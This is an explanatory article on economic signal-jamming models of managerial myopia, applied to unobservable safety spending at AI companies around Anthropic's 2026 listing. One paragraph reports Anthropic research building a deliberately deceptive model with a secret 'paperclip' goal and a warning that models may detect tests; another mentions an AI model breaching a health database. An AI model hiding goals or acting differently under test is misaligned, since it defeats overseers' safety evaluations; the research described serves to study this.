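# Unobservable safety spending and signal-jamming models of corporate myopia

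## What is hidden safety spending, and why might a manager cut it?

Hidden safety spending is money a firm puts into preventing accidents, security breaches or larger disasters, when outsiders cannot check how much it spends or how well. Since the 1980s, economists have studied why managers might cut hidden spending of all kinds, even when it is worth more than it costs. In one explanation, the signal-jamming model, a manager secretly alters a result that investors use to judge her, and the investors know she has reason to do so. Economists devised these models for ordinary companies, but the same worry now applies to companies that build advanced AI systems, which do much of their safety work out of public view and have begun to sell shares on the stock market.

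Suppose a manager has $10 million left to commit a few weeks before her firm closes its books for the quarter. She could fund a team that looks for dangerous faults in the firm's product, or leave the posts empty and report a profit $10 million higher. The team is worth funding because it would spare the firm future losses worth $15 million in today's money. But investors will see the profit figure and learn nothing about the team.

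Profit is part of the firm's *measured performance*, the figures outsiders use to judge it, which also include revenue growth and, for an AI company, benchmark scores. The team is a *hidden investment*, spending whose amount or quality outsiders cannot check when they value the firm. A manager who leaves the posts empty to raise this quarter's profit shows *managerial myopia*, which means giving up an investment worth more than it costs in order to improve current results. The term is a little misleading, because she may be fully aware of the $15 million.

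Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, now faces roughly this kind of choice. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) put its market value after the first day of trading at $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026) says the new shareholders will be watching for a business that can support itself financially. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion and an operating loss of more than half a billion. Raising or cutting safety research by a few hundred million dollars would noticeably change a loss of that size, but an outsider could not tell that safety spending was the reason. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urged investors to find out whether the authority to hold back a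 release would survive a missed revenue target.

### Why today's price matters to a manager

A share entitles its owner to part of the firm's future profits, so its price depends on what buyers expect those profits to be. In the standard formula the price is the sum of all expected future earnings, with each year's earnings discounted for the wait:

P = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + E₃/(1 + r)³ + …

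Here E₁ is the profit that investors expect next year, E₂ the profit they expect the year after, and r the yearly return they demand. If they expect the same profit E every year, the sum is E/r. So if investors expect a firm to earn $100 million a year and demand a 10% return, the firm is worth $1 billion.

Investors have to infer future profit largely from present profit. Suppose a manager leaves some posts empty, and the firm reports a profit of $110 million when investors expected $100 million. Investors know from experience that about half of such a surprise usually lasts, so they raise their forecast by $5 million a year, and the firm's value rises by $50 million. Had they known where the extra $10 million came from, they would have kept their forecast of ordinary profit and subtracted $15 million from the firm's value for future losses. Investors may well suspect such cuts and discount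 the reported profit, but Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that their suspicion does not remove the manager's temptation.

The temptation depends on the manager's *price weight*, meaning how much she cares about today's share price relative to the firm's long-run value. Most obviously, she may care about today's price because she plans to sell shares soon or because her pay depends on it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the stake of each of Anthropic's seven co-founders at more than $20 billion and the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. The shares they kept give them some reason to care about later prices too.

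A manager might also cut hidden safety spending to avoid a takeover. A low share price lets a bidder buy the firm cheaply, and the new owner may well replace the managers. Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, argued that when shareholders are imperfectly informed, a temporary dip in earnings can leave the stock undervalued and invite a bid at too low a price. Bidders do seem to respond to prices. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, estimated that a fall in valuation from the upper quartile of firms to the lower raises the likelihood of an acquisition by seven percentage points, against an average likelihood of 6%. Earlier researchers had found only a weak link because share prices rise when investors anticipate a bid, which masks the effect of a low price. The motive is probably weak at Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1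 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so a hostile bidder could not outvote it.

Fundraising matters more for AI companies. A firm that issues new shares raises more money per share when its price is high, and Stein's 1989 paper linked a small cash reserve to a higher weight on the share price. According to Phillips, Anthropic has paid for much of its computing by selling stakes to suppliers such as Amazon and Alphabet and by raising cash from other investors. He put its reserves after the listing at roughly $200 billion, a large sum, and its spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, about half of which is due before the end of 2030.

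Finally, a manager who owns no shares can still have a career reason to care about quarterly results, because boards and future employers judge managers by the same reported figures that investors read. The economist Bengt Holmström had already built a model of this sort for the labour market in 1982.

### What outsiders cannot see: amount, quality and result

The amount a firm spends on safety is, in principle, the easiest thing to reveal. Stein observed that outsiders can easily identify spending on a new factory, but that much other investment is mixed in with running costs. His examples were extra attention to clients, which earns their loyalty later, and low prices that win customers who will then find it costly to leave. Accounting rules separate research and development from other expenses, but that figure may combine a safety team's salaries with the cost of making the product more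 capable. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found no figure for safety research in a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, although the company had said that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in one sample week.

An investor who knew how much a company spent on safety still could not tell from that figure how good the work was. Two teams doing *alignment research*, which is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, can have the same payroll even if one finds a serious flaw and the other produces papers of no practical use.

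Insiders have trouble with this as well. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a 2023 meeting at Anthropic where the researcher Evan Hubinger explained a plan to build a deliberately deceptive model. It would have a public goal, known to its users, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then see whether standard training removed the deception. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, pointed out that training might destroy naive deception simply because such deception is inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but said that if training did remove the deception, the team would not know whether it had just failed to try hard enough to produce deception in the first place. The difficulty remains. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that its models may be aware of its tests, and called this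 "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

The result of safety work is the hardest part to observe because it is mostly *averted harm*, meaning accidents, breaches or catastrophes that don't happen. The loyal clients that Stein's attentive firm eventually gains show up in its revenue, so investors can see the results of an investment they could not observe. Averted harm provides no such evidence, since a year without an accident could be due to good safety work or luck.

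A year without a serious accident gives an investor little evidence about whether a firm's safety team is competent. Suppose that a competent team cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 2% to 1%, while an incompetent one leaves it at 2%, and that the investor initially thinks each kind of team is equally likely. The chance of a year without an accident is 99% with the competent team and 98% with the incompetent one. After one such year, by Bayes' rule, her confidence that the team is competent rises from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.98), or about 50.3%. Ten such years in a row would raise it to about 52.5%. An accident in the first year would be stronger evidence, lowering her confidence to one third, but would still leave a fair chance that the team was competent and the firm unlucky.

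This difficulty is greater for rarer harms. If a warehouse operator records hundreds of minor injuries a year and reports them honestly, outsiders have plenty of evidence by which to judge its safety. AI companies have smaller failures too. Wang and Soni mention a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. Such incidents give outsiders some evidence, but it is far from clear how well small failures predict catastrophic ones.

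### From the takeover debates to AI companies

The suspicion that managers sacrifice the future to the present predates the formal models. In 1980 Robert Hayes and William Abernathy published "Managing Our Way to Economic Decline" in the *Harvard Business Review*. According to James R. Martin's summary of the article, productivity growth in US manufacturing was 2.8% from about 1960 to 1978, against 5.4% in Germany and 8.2% in Japan. Articles in *Newsweek* and *Forbes* soon made similar accusations against managers. Merchant and Bruns, in *Measurements to Cure Management Myopia*, remarked that such charges are appealingly simple, and noted that measures of current profitability encourage short-term actions. The productivity figures don't establish that short horizons caused the US lag.

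Critics then pointed to hostile takeovers, in which a bidder buys a firm against its management's wishes, as the mechanism. A 1986 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, set out their case that pressure for short-term performance made institutional investors too eager to sell to any bidder who offered a small premium. Harold Williams, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, thought the threat of takeover had a real cost to the economy, even though nobody could quantify it. Stein also discusses some survey evidence from Abegglen and Stalk (1985), who reported on the objectives of about 500 large American and Japanese companies. American executives ranked a rising share price second out of nine objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last. Abegglen and Stalk attributed the difference partly to insiders' dominance of Japanese boards,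 which made hostile takeovers less of a threat.

Many academic economists doubted that pressure from investors makes managers myopic. Michael Jensen, the best-known of the sceptics, argued in 1986 that a manager who cares about the share price has no reason to be myopic, since investors in an efficient market would not be fooled by inflated earnings. He thought their pressure disciplined managers who would otherwise spend shareholders' money on their own preferences, and that managers' complaints about it were self-serving. Consistent with his view, John McConnell and Chris Muscarella (1985) found that share prices outside the oil industry rose when firms announced more investment. But investors know about announced investments, so the study is weak evidence about hidden ones.

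Other evidence fit both readings. Steven Kaplan found in 1988 that firms cut both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, which are purchases financed largely with borrowed money. Jensen's side could interpret the cuts as eliminating waste. Stein pointed out that some of the lost projects may have been good ones recorded as operating expenses, so cutting them would have looked like an improvement in efficiency. He accepted Jensen's premise that the market is not fooled but denied that Jensen's conclusion follows from it.

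Four decades later commentators took up the same argument about AI companies. In June 2026 Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* described Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation as a way to keep short-term profit motives from affecting safety. This legal form requires the board to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt the bottom line, "the stock price will react". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expected the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was already playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

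Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company would not bend to business pressure and that the listing had left it financially stronger and more resolved to do the right thing. The point about financial strength has some support in Stein's model, where a larger cash reserve lowers the price weight. The company's statement, quoted by Wang and Soni, that the market will reward reliable and secure AI systems is harder to assess, because the market can reward only what is observable. These are all opinions and promises from before the listing or just after it, so evidence about behaviour has to come from firms with longer records.

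### Short horizons or harm to other people

The manager in the $10 million example hurt her own shareholders, who lost $15 million in future value so that the quarter would look better. Much of the concern about AI safety is instead about externalities. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on people outside the firm and that the firm does not pay or get paid for, as when a factory pollutes a river that other people drink from. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct", most of whom own no shares in it. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School called the prospect of AI capability outpacing safety a governance issue "with potentially societal consequences".

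Suppose the team still costs $10 million, but now prevents $200 million in losses to strangers and only $6 million in losses to the firm. Society would clearly benefit from the team, but even a perfectly patient manager who ignored the share price would turn it down, because her firm would lose $4 million on it. Showing investors exactly what she was doing wouldn't help if they care only about their returns.

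The main question is whether managers cut worthwhile safety spending because outsiders cannot see it, and whether alignment research is especially exposed to such cuts. A safety budget that looks too small has two rival explanations. One is short horizons, where managers who put a high weight on the share price trade hidden safety for visible results, which harms the firm's own long-term owners, among others. The other is externality, where the firm may be spending what suits its owners while other people carry the risk. The two explanations differ in what they predict for a firm whose owners never intend to sell and can see everything its managers do. Such a firm would fund its safety team properly if short horizons were the cause, but its budget would stay small if the cause were externality.

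## How can managers underinvest when investors are not fooled?

Stein answered Jensen with a model in which investors guess exactly how much the manager has inflated earnings and price the shares correctly. The manager still inflates earnings, and gives up good investments to do so.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

Stein began with what a firm would earn if its manager never interfered. These natural earnings, n, have a lasting part z and a passing part v:

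nₜ = zₜ + vₜ, where zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The subscript t stands for the year. Each year a random change u permanently raises or lowers the lasting part, as when a rival takes customers for good. The passing part is random noise that does not carry over to the next year, such as the cost of a lawsuit. Neither investors nor the manager can see the two parts separately, so she knows no more than they do about how good the firm is, but only she knows what actions she takes.

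What she does is raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's. Stein treated this as borrowing an amount b from next year at a cost of c(b), so that reported earnings are

eₜ = nₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

The manager "borrows" without a lender by skipping some spending that would have paid off later, and the firm "repays" when the benefits fail to arrive. The first dollar borrowed costs the firm 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the yearly return that shareholders demand, because she starts by skipping a project that barely earns that return. Each further dollar costs more because she must skip better projects. The firm's long-run value is highest if she borrows nothing.

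Each year the manager collects her share of earnings as a dividend, sells a fraction λ of her shares at the market price P and keeps the rest. She chooses b to maximise

eₜ + λPₜ + (1 − λ)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r)

λ is the weight she puts on the share price. Stein used the sale of shares for convenience, but λ could equally stand for the probability of a takeover or the firm's need to issue new stock. Later earnings drop out because this year's borrowing doesn't affect them.

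### Why the manager cannot stop

Investors see reported earnings but not the borrowing. They expect the manager to borrow some constant amount b* every year, and they undo its effect by subtracting b* from reported earnings and adding back c(b*). They then forecast future earnings from the corrected figures for this year and earlier years. The weight they put on the current year, β, depends on q, the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the noise:

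β = √(q + q²/4) − q/2

If the noise has twice the variance of the lasting changes, β is 0.5, and investors expect half of any surprise to last. If the noise has 90 times the variance, β is 0.1. A $1 surprise raises the forecast for every future year by β dollars, and so the share price by β/r dollars.

Suppose that β is 0.5, shareholders demand 10% a year, and the manager sells 5% of her shares each year. (Stein gave no numbers of his own.) For each dollar she borrows, measured in proportion to her holding, she gets $1 in dividends now. The price also rises by $5, and by selling 5% of her shares she collects 25 cents of that. Against this $1.25 she has to set 95% of next year's loss, discounted by 10%. She therefore goes on borrowing until another dollar would cost the firm about $1.45 next year. In general she stops where

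c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − λ)] × [1 + λβ/r]

and c′(b) is the cost next year of the last dollar borrowed. If she put no weight on the price, she would stop at $1.10, which is the efficient point. With a price weight of just 5% she turns down investments that return up to 45%.

This condition does not depend on the investors' guess, b*. They subtract the same amount from whatever the manager reports, so an extra dollar of earnings moves the price by the same amount however suspicious they are. They guess correctly because they can work out the condition themselves. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole had already used the same signal-jamming method to study predatory competition between firms.

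A manager who stopped borrowing from future earnings on her own would appear to be in trouble. Suppose that natural earnings are $100 million a year, and that each year she borrows $10 million from the next year's earnings and repays $13 million for the year before. She reports $97 million, less than an honest manager would, and investors correctly work out that natural earnings are $100 million. If she stops borrowing, she still has to repay last year's $13 million, so she reports $87 million. Investors cannot tell this from a bad year. They attribute half of the $10 million shortfall to a lasting decline, and the firm's value falls by $50 million. Her reported earnings would recover to about $100 million the following year, but by then she would have sold some shares at the low price, or a bidder might have bought the firm.

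Stein compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Both sides would prefer that the manager borrow nothing and that the investors take her earnings at face value. But if the investors did so, she would gain by borrowing.

### When current earnings matter less

The manager's temptation to borrow grows with both the price weight and β. In the numerical example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 makes her stop borrowing when another dollar costs $1.22 rather than $1.45. The temptation is weaker when β is low because investors who learn little from this year's earnings don't reward her much for raising them.

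Stein used this result to answer another of Jensen's arguments. Jensen had cited start-ups such as Genentech, which had high share prices while investing heavily and losing money, as evidence that the stock market does not discourage long-term investment. Stein replied that a start-up's future may depend on a product it has yet to develop, so investors can learn very little from its current earnings. A money manager told him that analysts of high-technology start-ups joked that they don't worry about current earnings until those earnings turn positive. The same investors who overlook a start-up's losses could put much more pressure on a mature firm.

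Merging a research firm with a mature business can therefore be harmful even if the mature business has plenty of cash. Investors treat the combined firm's earnings as informative, so its manager may take money from research to improve them. Stein's example was Analog Devices, a US semiconductor manufacturer that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology firms. Those firms' losses did not appear in Analog's reported income until accounting standards changed in 1985. Over the next three years, the newly reported expenses averaged 18% of profits. Analog's investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while its in-house research budget kept growing. This is only one company, and since Analog reported the venture expenses on a separate line, investors could have allowed for them.

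The model also implies that share prices can rise when firms announce more investment even if managers are underinvesting. A manager who accepts only projects returning at least 45% announces better projects, on average, than one who accepts anything above 10%, so investors should welcome her announcements more. McConnell and Muscarella's finding that prices rise on such announcements is therefore consistent with underinvestment.

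### Careers and takeovers

Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982, republished in 1999) has the same logic, but the hidden action, effort, is useful. A manager's output is the sum of her talent, her effort and noise. Employers see only the output, and each year they pay her what they expect her to produce. She works hard so that they will think she is talented. They correctly anticipate her effort and allow for it, but if she slackened, they would attribute the drop in output to a lack of talent. Holmström compared her position to a rat race.

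The rat race gives the manager a reason to work even though nothing rewards her effort directly. If talent drifts over time, effort settles at a level where its marginal cost to her is a fraction δβ/(1 − δ(1 − β)) of its marginal product. Here δ is the value she puts today on a dollar next year, and β is again the weight on the latest result. At the efficient level the fraction would be 1. With δ at 0.9, it is 82% if β is 0.5 and 47% if β is 0.1. So more informative results bring Holmström's manager, who impresses people by working, closer to the efficient choice, but take Stein's manager, who impresses them by skipping an investment, further from it.

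Even in Holmström's model, the effects of career concerns are mixed. Young managers can work too hard because employers know little about them, so each result counts for more. Career concerns can also give managers an attitude to risk that doesn't suit the firm. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper, but its conclusions survived.

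Narayanan (1985) used the career motive to explain myopia. In his model, a manager has private information about her decisions and may choose a project that pays early over one that is better for shareholders, because early profits build her reputation sooner and so raise her wages. The incentive is weaker for managers who have more experience or longer contracts, or who run riskier firms.

In Stein's 1988 takeover model, the manager knows something about the firm that shareholders don't. If the firm is good, she may sacrifice some future value to raise current earnings, so that investors price it as good rather than average and a bidder can't buy it cheaply. Economists call this signalling because investors learn something true from the sacrifice. In the 1989 signal-jamming model, the manager has no such knowledge, so investors learn nothing from the sacrifice. Stein therefore thought jamming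 might be worse for society, since signalling at least makes share prices more accurate, which could direct money to better uses.

An outsider who sees a company cut research to reach an earnings target cannot conclude from the cut alone that its managers are jamming, because they may be signalling. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, modelled firms whose share price has just fallen. A manager who knows that the damage is temporary can cut research to lift earnings, and a firm with lasting damage would find it costly to copy her. They tested this using a 2003 scandal at US mutual funds. Investors withdrew money, and the funds sold shares for reasons unrelated to the companies they owned. Among companies more exposed to the scandal, those that met or just beat forecasts by cutting research had better returns over the next three years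 than comparable firms. In the model, the cuts still left investment below the efficient level.

### A worked safety example (author's illustration)

A simplified version of Stein's model shows how much hidden safety spending a manager might cut. Let the firm's current earnings, in millions of dollars, be

e = θ − s + ε

where θ is its lasting profitability, s is hidden safety spending and ε is noise. Its later value is kθ + 2A√s. The first term is the future profit that comes from lasting profitability. The second is the averted harm, counting only losses to the firm itself, and the square root means that each extra dollar of safety spending averts less than the one before.

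Let A be 10 and k be 5. When safety spending is s, an extra dollar averts 10/√s dollars of later losses, so the firm should keep spending until s reaches 100, where the extra dollar averts exactly $1. At that point it has averted losses of 200 at a cost of 100, for a net gain of 100.

Investors see e but not s. They expect some level of safety spending, and when earnings differ from what they expected, they attribute a fraction β of the surprise to lasting profitability. An unseen dollar of safety spending therefore lowers the share price by kβ. The manager maximises e + λP + (1 − λ)(kθ + 2A√s), which is Stein's formula without the discounting, and her best choice satisfies

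A/√s = (1 + λkβ)/(1 − λ)

The left side is the later benefit of the last dollar the manager spends on safety, and the right side is the benefit she requires to spend it. With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.2, the right side is 1.5/0.8, or 1.875. She spends 28.4 instead of 100 and rejects safety work that would return up to $1.87 to the firm for each dollar spent. Averted losses fall from 200 to 106.7, so the net gain falls from 100 to 78.2, and the firm loses 21.8 in value.

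The table gives the part of her payoff that depends on safety spending.

| | She spends 100 | She spends 28.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect 100 | 100.0 | 132.7 |
| Investors expect 28.4 | 45.6 | 78.2 |

Whatever investors expect, the manager gains 32.7 by spending 28.4 instead of 100. If she spends 100 when investors expect 28.4, earnings come in 71.6 below expectations and the share price falls by 179. She therefore spends 28.4 and ends up with 78.2, although she would have had 100 if she could have committed in advance to spending 100.

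With β at 0.1, she spends 52.9 and the loss is 7.4. Even if investors learned nothing from earnings, she would spend only 64, because she pays for safety out of current earnings and sells a fifth of the later benefit at a price that does not reflect it. Spending also depends heavily on the price weight, λ. With β back at 0.5, halving λ to 0.1 raises spending to 51.8, while raising it to 0.5 cuts spending to 4.9.

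The square root affects the exact amounts but not the $1.87 benefit that the manager demands from her last dollar. If the first 90 of safety spending were indispensable and anything beyond it nearly useless, she would still demand $1.87 but would cut very little. Cuts are deepest at firms that could do a lot of safety work that is moderately valuable but not urgent.

### Which assumptions carry the result

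The first is secrecy. If investors could see s, they would add it back to earnings when judging lasting profitability and include the averted harm in the price. An extra dollar of safety would then raise the price by A/√s instead of lowering it by kβ. The manager would spend 100 whatever her price weight, because she could no longer avoid the loss from a cut by selling shares. This requires investors to know what the spending achieves. If they saw only the total, she could keep it at 100 but spend it on work that does more for this year's earnings.

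Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023) found evidence that firms with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved, particularly if managers gave priority to the current share price. But some myopia could remain even if investors saw all of a firm's investment. Stein noted that a manager with private knowledge of the firm's prospects might still sacrifice investment openly, for example by borrowing to buy back shares. Firms can also spend too much on what investors see.

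A price weight of zero would also bring safety spending back to 100, even if the spending were completely secret, but owners might not want to set it that low. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, estimated a model in which short-term pressure disciplines managers and raises firm value by about 1%, although it reduces research. Thakor (2020), in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, argued that managers prefer long projects because these let them extract more from the firm, so a short horizon is best for some firms. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole, whose work Stein discussed, pointed out that owners who cannot see an investment will mistake its cost for a lack of managerial effort. An owner who stopped rewarding current results to protect hidden safety work would therefore also protect lazy managers. Owners are likely to keep the price weight even where everyone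 knows it reduces safety spending.

One prediction about price pressure has some support. According to *Does the Stock Market Harm Investment Incentives?*, listed US firms invest less than similar unlisted ones, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to current profits. This fits the role of β in Stein's model. But matching may not remove all the other differences between the two groups, and the investment researchers can measure is what Stein thought managers were least likely to cut.

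The third assumption is that the manager cannot bind herself. A promise to spend 100 would not work, because she would gain 32.7 by breaking it if investors believed her. A contract that specified s would work only if somebody could check s, and then the spending would no longer be secret. But a contract can also change λ, for instance by forbidding her to sell shares for several years, and that does not require anyone to see the safety spending. Laffont and Tirole concluded that managers must keep a stake until the investment's results show up in earnings, and that some barriers to takeovers may be worth having for this reason. When the result is averted harm, the wait could be very long.

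Such contracts have side effects. Narayanan (1996), in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon*, found that managers paid entirely in cash invest too little in the long term and those paid entirely in stock invest too much, while a mix of cash and restricted stock can produce the efficient amount. Flammer and Bansal (2017) compared firms where shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay narrowly passed with firms where they narrowly failed. Firms that adopted the proposals rose in value and invested more in innovation and stakeholder relations. This is fairly good evidence that managers' horizons affect investment, though the study did not measure hidden safety work.

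### Does market efficiency guarantee efficient investment?

In *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Hellwig (2026) argued that efficient markets are sufficient for efficient investment, and that even small departures from market efficiency almost always produce short-termism. This seems to contradict Stein's model, in which the market is efficient and the firm still underinvests.

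The two models differ in what buyers can see. In Hellwig's model, the first owners of a firm choose how much capital to install and then sell the firm to a second group. The price depends on a public signal about the firm's prospects and on the amount of capital actually installed. If the market is efficient, the sellers receive the full expected return on every unit of capital, so they install the right amount.

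This corresponds to the worked example when investors can observe s. Hellwig's first owners depend entirely on the sale price, which amounts to a price weight of 1. At that weight, a manager spends 100 on safety if investors can see the spending and nothing if they cannot. Hellwig also assumed that shareholders control the firm directly, which sets aside conflicts between them and managers. His theorem holds for investment that buyers can observe, and Stein's model is a counterexample to any broader claim that efficient prices are enough to prevent underinvestment.

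Inefficient markets cause a different problem in Hellwig's model, where the share price overreacts to news. Owners may abandon profitable firms after bad news. If the possible gains are large enough, they may also invest too much before the news arrives, hoping to sell at an inflated price. Hellwig cited Stein's paper among works that attribute short-termism to psychological or belief biases, which is a mistake because the manager and investors in Stein's model are rational. Correcting investors' biases would therefore not increase hidden safety spending in Stein's model.

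## Why would firms spend too little on what is hidden and too much on what shows?

Stein's manager skips good investments because investors cannot see them. If investors could see how much she spent but not how productive the spending was, she might spend too much instead. *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1993) showed that a concern for today's share price can lead to either error, depending on what investors cannot see.

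### When investors see the amount but not the quality

If investors cannot see the spending, firms spend too little, for the reason Stein gave. If investors can see it, they use it to judge how good a firm's projects are, which they don't know. A firm with good projects has more reason to invest, so investors take high spending as a good sign. A manager who wants a high share price now will therefore keep spending even when another dollar no longer earns back its cost.

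A modified version of the earlier safety example shows how this works (the numbers are again the author's illustration). In that example, spending s on safety spared the firm later losses of 2A√s, and with A at 10 the firm did best by spending 100. Now let A measure the quality of the safety team, and suppose investors can see s but not A. A capable team still has an A of 10. A mediocre team has an A of 8, and its firm does best by spending 64, for a net gain of 64. The price weight is 0.2, so each manager sells a fifth of the later benefit at the value investors put on it.

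If investors assumed that any firm spending 100 had a capable team, the manager of the mediocre team would spend 100 too. She would sell a fifth of the benefit as if A were 10 and keep the rest at its true value, so her effective A would be 8.4. Her payoff would be 2 × 8.4 × √100 − 100, or 68, which is more than the 64 she gets when investors know what her team is like. Investors therefore can't conclude that a firm spending 100 has a capable team. The firm with the capable team has to spend about 120 to set itself apart, because at that level the other manager no longer gains by copying it. The two firms might also end up spending the same amount, in which case investors couldn't tell them apart.

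The table shows what the firm with the capable team spends when it sets itself apart and in the other two cases. The best amount is always 100, and the first row uses the earlier β of 0.5.

| What investors see | Price weight 0.2 | Price weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings only | 28 | 5 |
| Earnings and the amount spent on safety | 120 | 172 |
| Earnings, the amount and the team's quality | 100 | 100 |

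A higher price weight makes both errors worse. In this example, at a price weight of 0.2, overspending costs the firm only about 1, against 21.8 for the cut in hidden spending, and it shows investors which team is capable. Overspending also occurs only if the two teams are fairly close in quality. If the weaker team had an A of 5, copying would be so unattractive that the capable team could spend 100 and investors could still tell the two apart.

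Employees, as well as investors, draw conclusions from what a firm spends. Almazan, Chen and Titman (2010), in *Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices*, modelled a firm whose top executives know more about its prospects than its lower-level managers do. The lower-level managers take heavy investment as good news and work harder, which gives the executives another reason to invest visibly. Similarly, an AI company might make its safety work conspicuous to recruit researchers who worry about safety.

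The last row of the table assumes that the market prices visible spending correctly. *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies* (Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, 2023) dropped that assumption. In its model, a firm's owners make a visible investment and then sell some of their shares to traders, many of whom have a little private information. The price overreacts to this information, so on average it gives too much weight to extreme outcomes. The owners respond by investing too much in projects that might succeed spectacularly and too little in projects that might fail disastrously. The paper did not consider safety spending, but if buyers give too much weight to disasters, owners who are about to sell may overspend on a safeguard that buyers can see and understand.

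### When only some of the work is measured

In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem inside organisations. An employee has several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. If he rewards those, she has a reason to neglect the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores will probably spend less time encouraging their curiosity.

Suppose a safety researcher divides a 40-hour week between running standard tests and looking for faults that no standard test covers. The two tasks are equally useful, and she chooses to spend 20 hours on each. Her employer then introduces a bonus for completed tests, which doubles what she personally gets out of testing. If the returns to each task follow the same square-root pattern as before, she will spend 32 hours on tests and 8 on looking for other faults. Her employer can see that her testing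 output has risen by 26%, but not that her other output has fallen by 37% and the total value of her work has dropped by about 5%.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that when one of a worker's tasks is hard to measure, the employer may do best to offer weak incentives for all of them, even though a bonus might persuade her to work longer hours. Owners do much the same when they tie a manager's pay less closely to the share price to protect hidden investment.

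Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016), in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, found a similar problem in the stock market. They distinguished hard information that others can verify, such as earnings, from soft information, such as the skill of a firm's staff or the satisfaction of its customers. In their model, more precise hard information can lead the manager to invest less when soft information remains out of investors' reach.

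Each firm in the model is equally likely to be high or low quality, and ordinary investors can't tell which. A low-quality firm always has low earnings. A high-quality firm can make an intangible investment that raises its long-run value but may lower its current earnings. If it invests half the money available, it has a one-in-four chance of low earnings, and if it invests everything, low earnings are certain.

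Suppose investors expect high-quality firms to invest half. If the earnings report is too vague to be informative, they still think the firm is equally likely to be high or low quality. If the report is exact and shows low earnings, they lower their estimate of the chance that the firm is high quality to 20%. A manager who cares about the share price can make this downgrade less likely by investing less, and the more precise the report, the more she gains by doing so.

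A manager invests too little when investors can learn only about the firm's earnings. She would invest the right amount if they could also learn its long-run value, or if they could learn neither. Firms still have a reason to report precisely. When reports are vague, investors who might have to sell in a hurry fear losing money to better-informed traders, so they demand a larger stake for the same funds. A firm with poor investment opportunities may as well report precisely because it has little to lose, and so may a firm with excellent ones because its manager will take them anyway. Vague reporting is most useful to firms whose opportunities fall in between. If this carries over to safety, moderately valuable safety work is most at risk.

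Some companies have used this argument. *The Real Costs of Disclosure* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, cited Google, which announced when it went public that it would not forecast its earnings. Its founders wrote that "artificially creating short term target numbers serves our shareholders poorly". Porsche lost its place in a German share index in 2001 because it refused to report quarterly, saying that quarterly reporting would lead to myopia. These cases are weak evidence, since managers who simply dislike scrutiny would say the same.

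More precise information does not always draw money away from long-term work. Dessaint and colleagues found that firms with short-term projects invested more when investors' short-term information improved, and firms with long-term projects did the same when long-term information improved. The danger seems to arise when investors get better at judging one kind of work but still cannot judge another. A more precise safety test could therefore draw money away from safety work that the test does not cover.

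### Cutting research to show strength

Managers may also cut hidden work to signal strength. In *Information Externalities Share Price Based Incentives and Managerial Behaviour*, Grant, King and Polak surveyed models of managers whose rewards depend on short-term share prices. They found that such rewards can cause inefficient behaviour whether managers hide what they do or what kind of firm they run. Signalling requires both to be hidden, while signal-jamming requires only that managers hide what they do.

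Aghamolla and colleagues used the 2003 scandal at US mutual funds to test for signalling. The scandal began in September, when New York's attorney general announced the first case of illegal trading, and it eventually involved 25 fund families. By one estimate, these families lost an average of 14.1% of their assets within a year and 24.3% within two. When these funds sold a company's shares and the price fell, investors could not be sure that the selling was the only cause.

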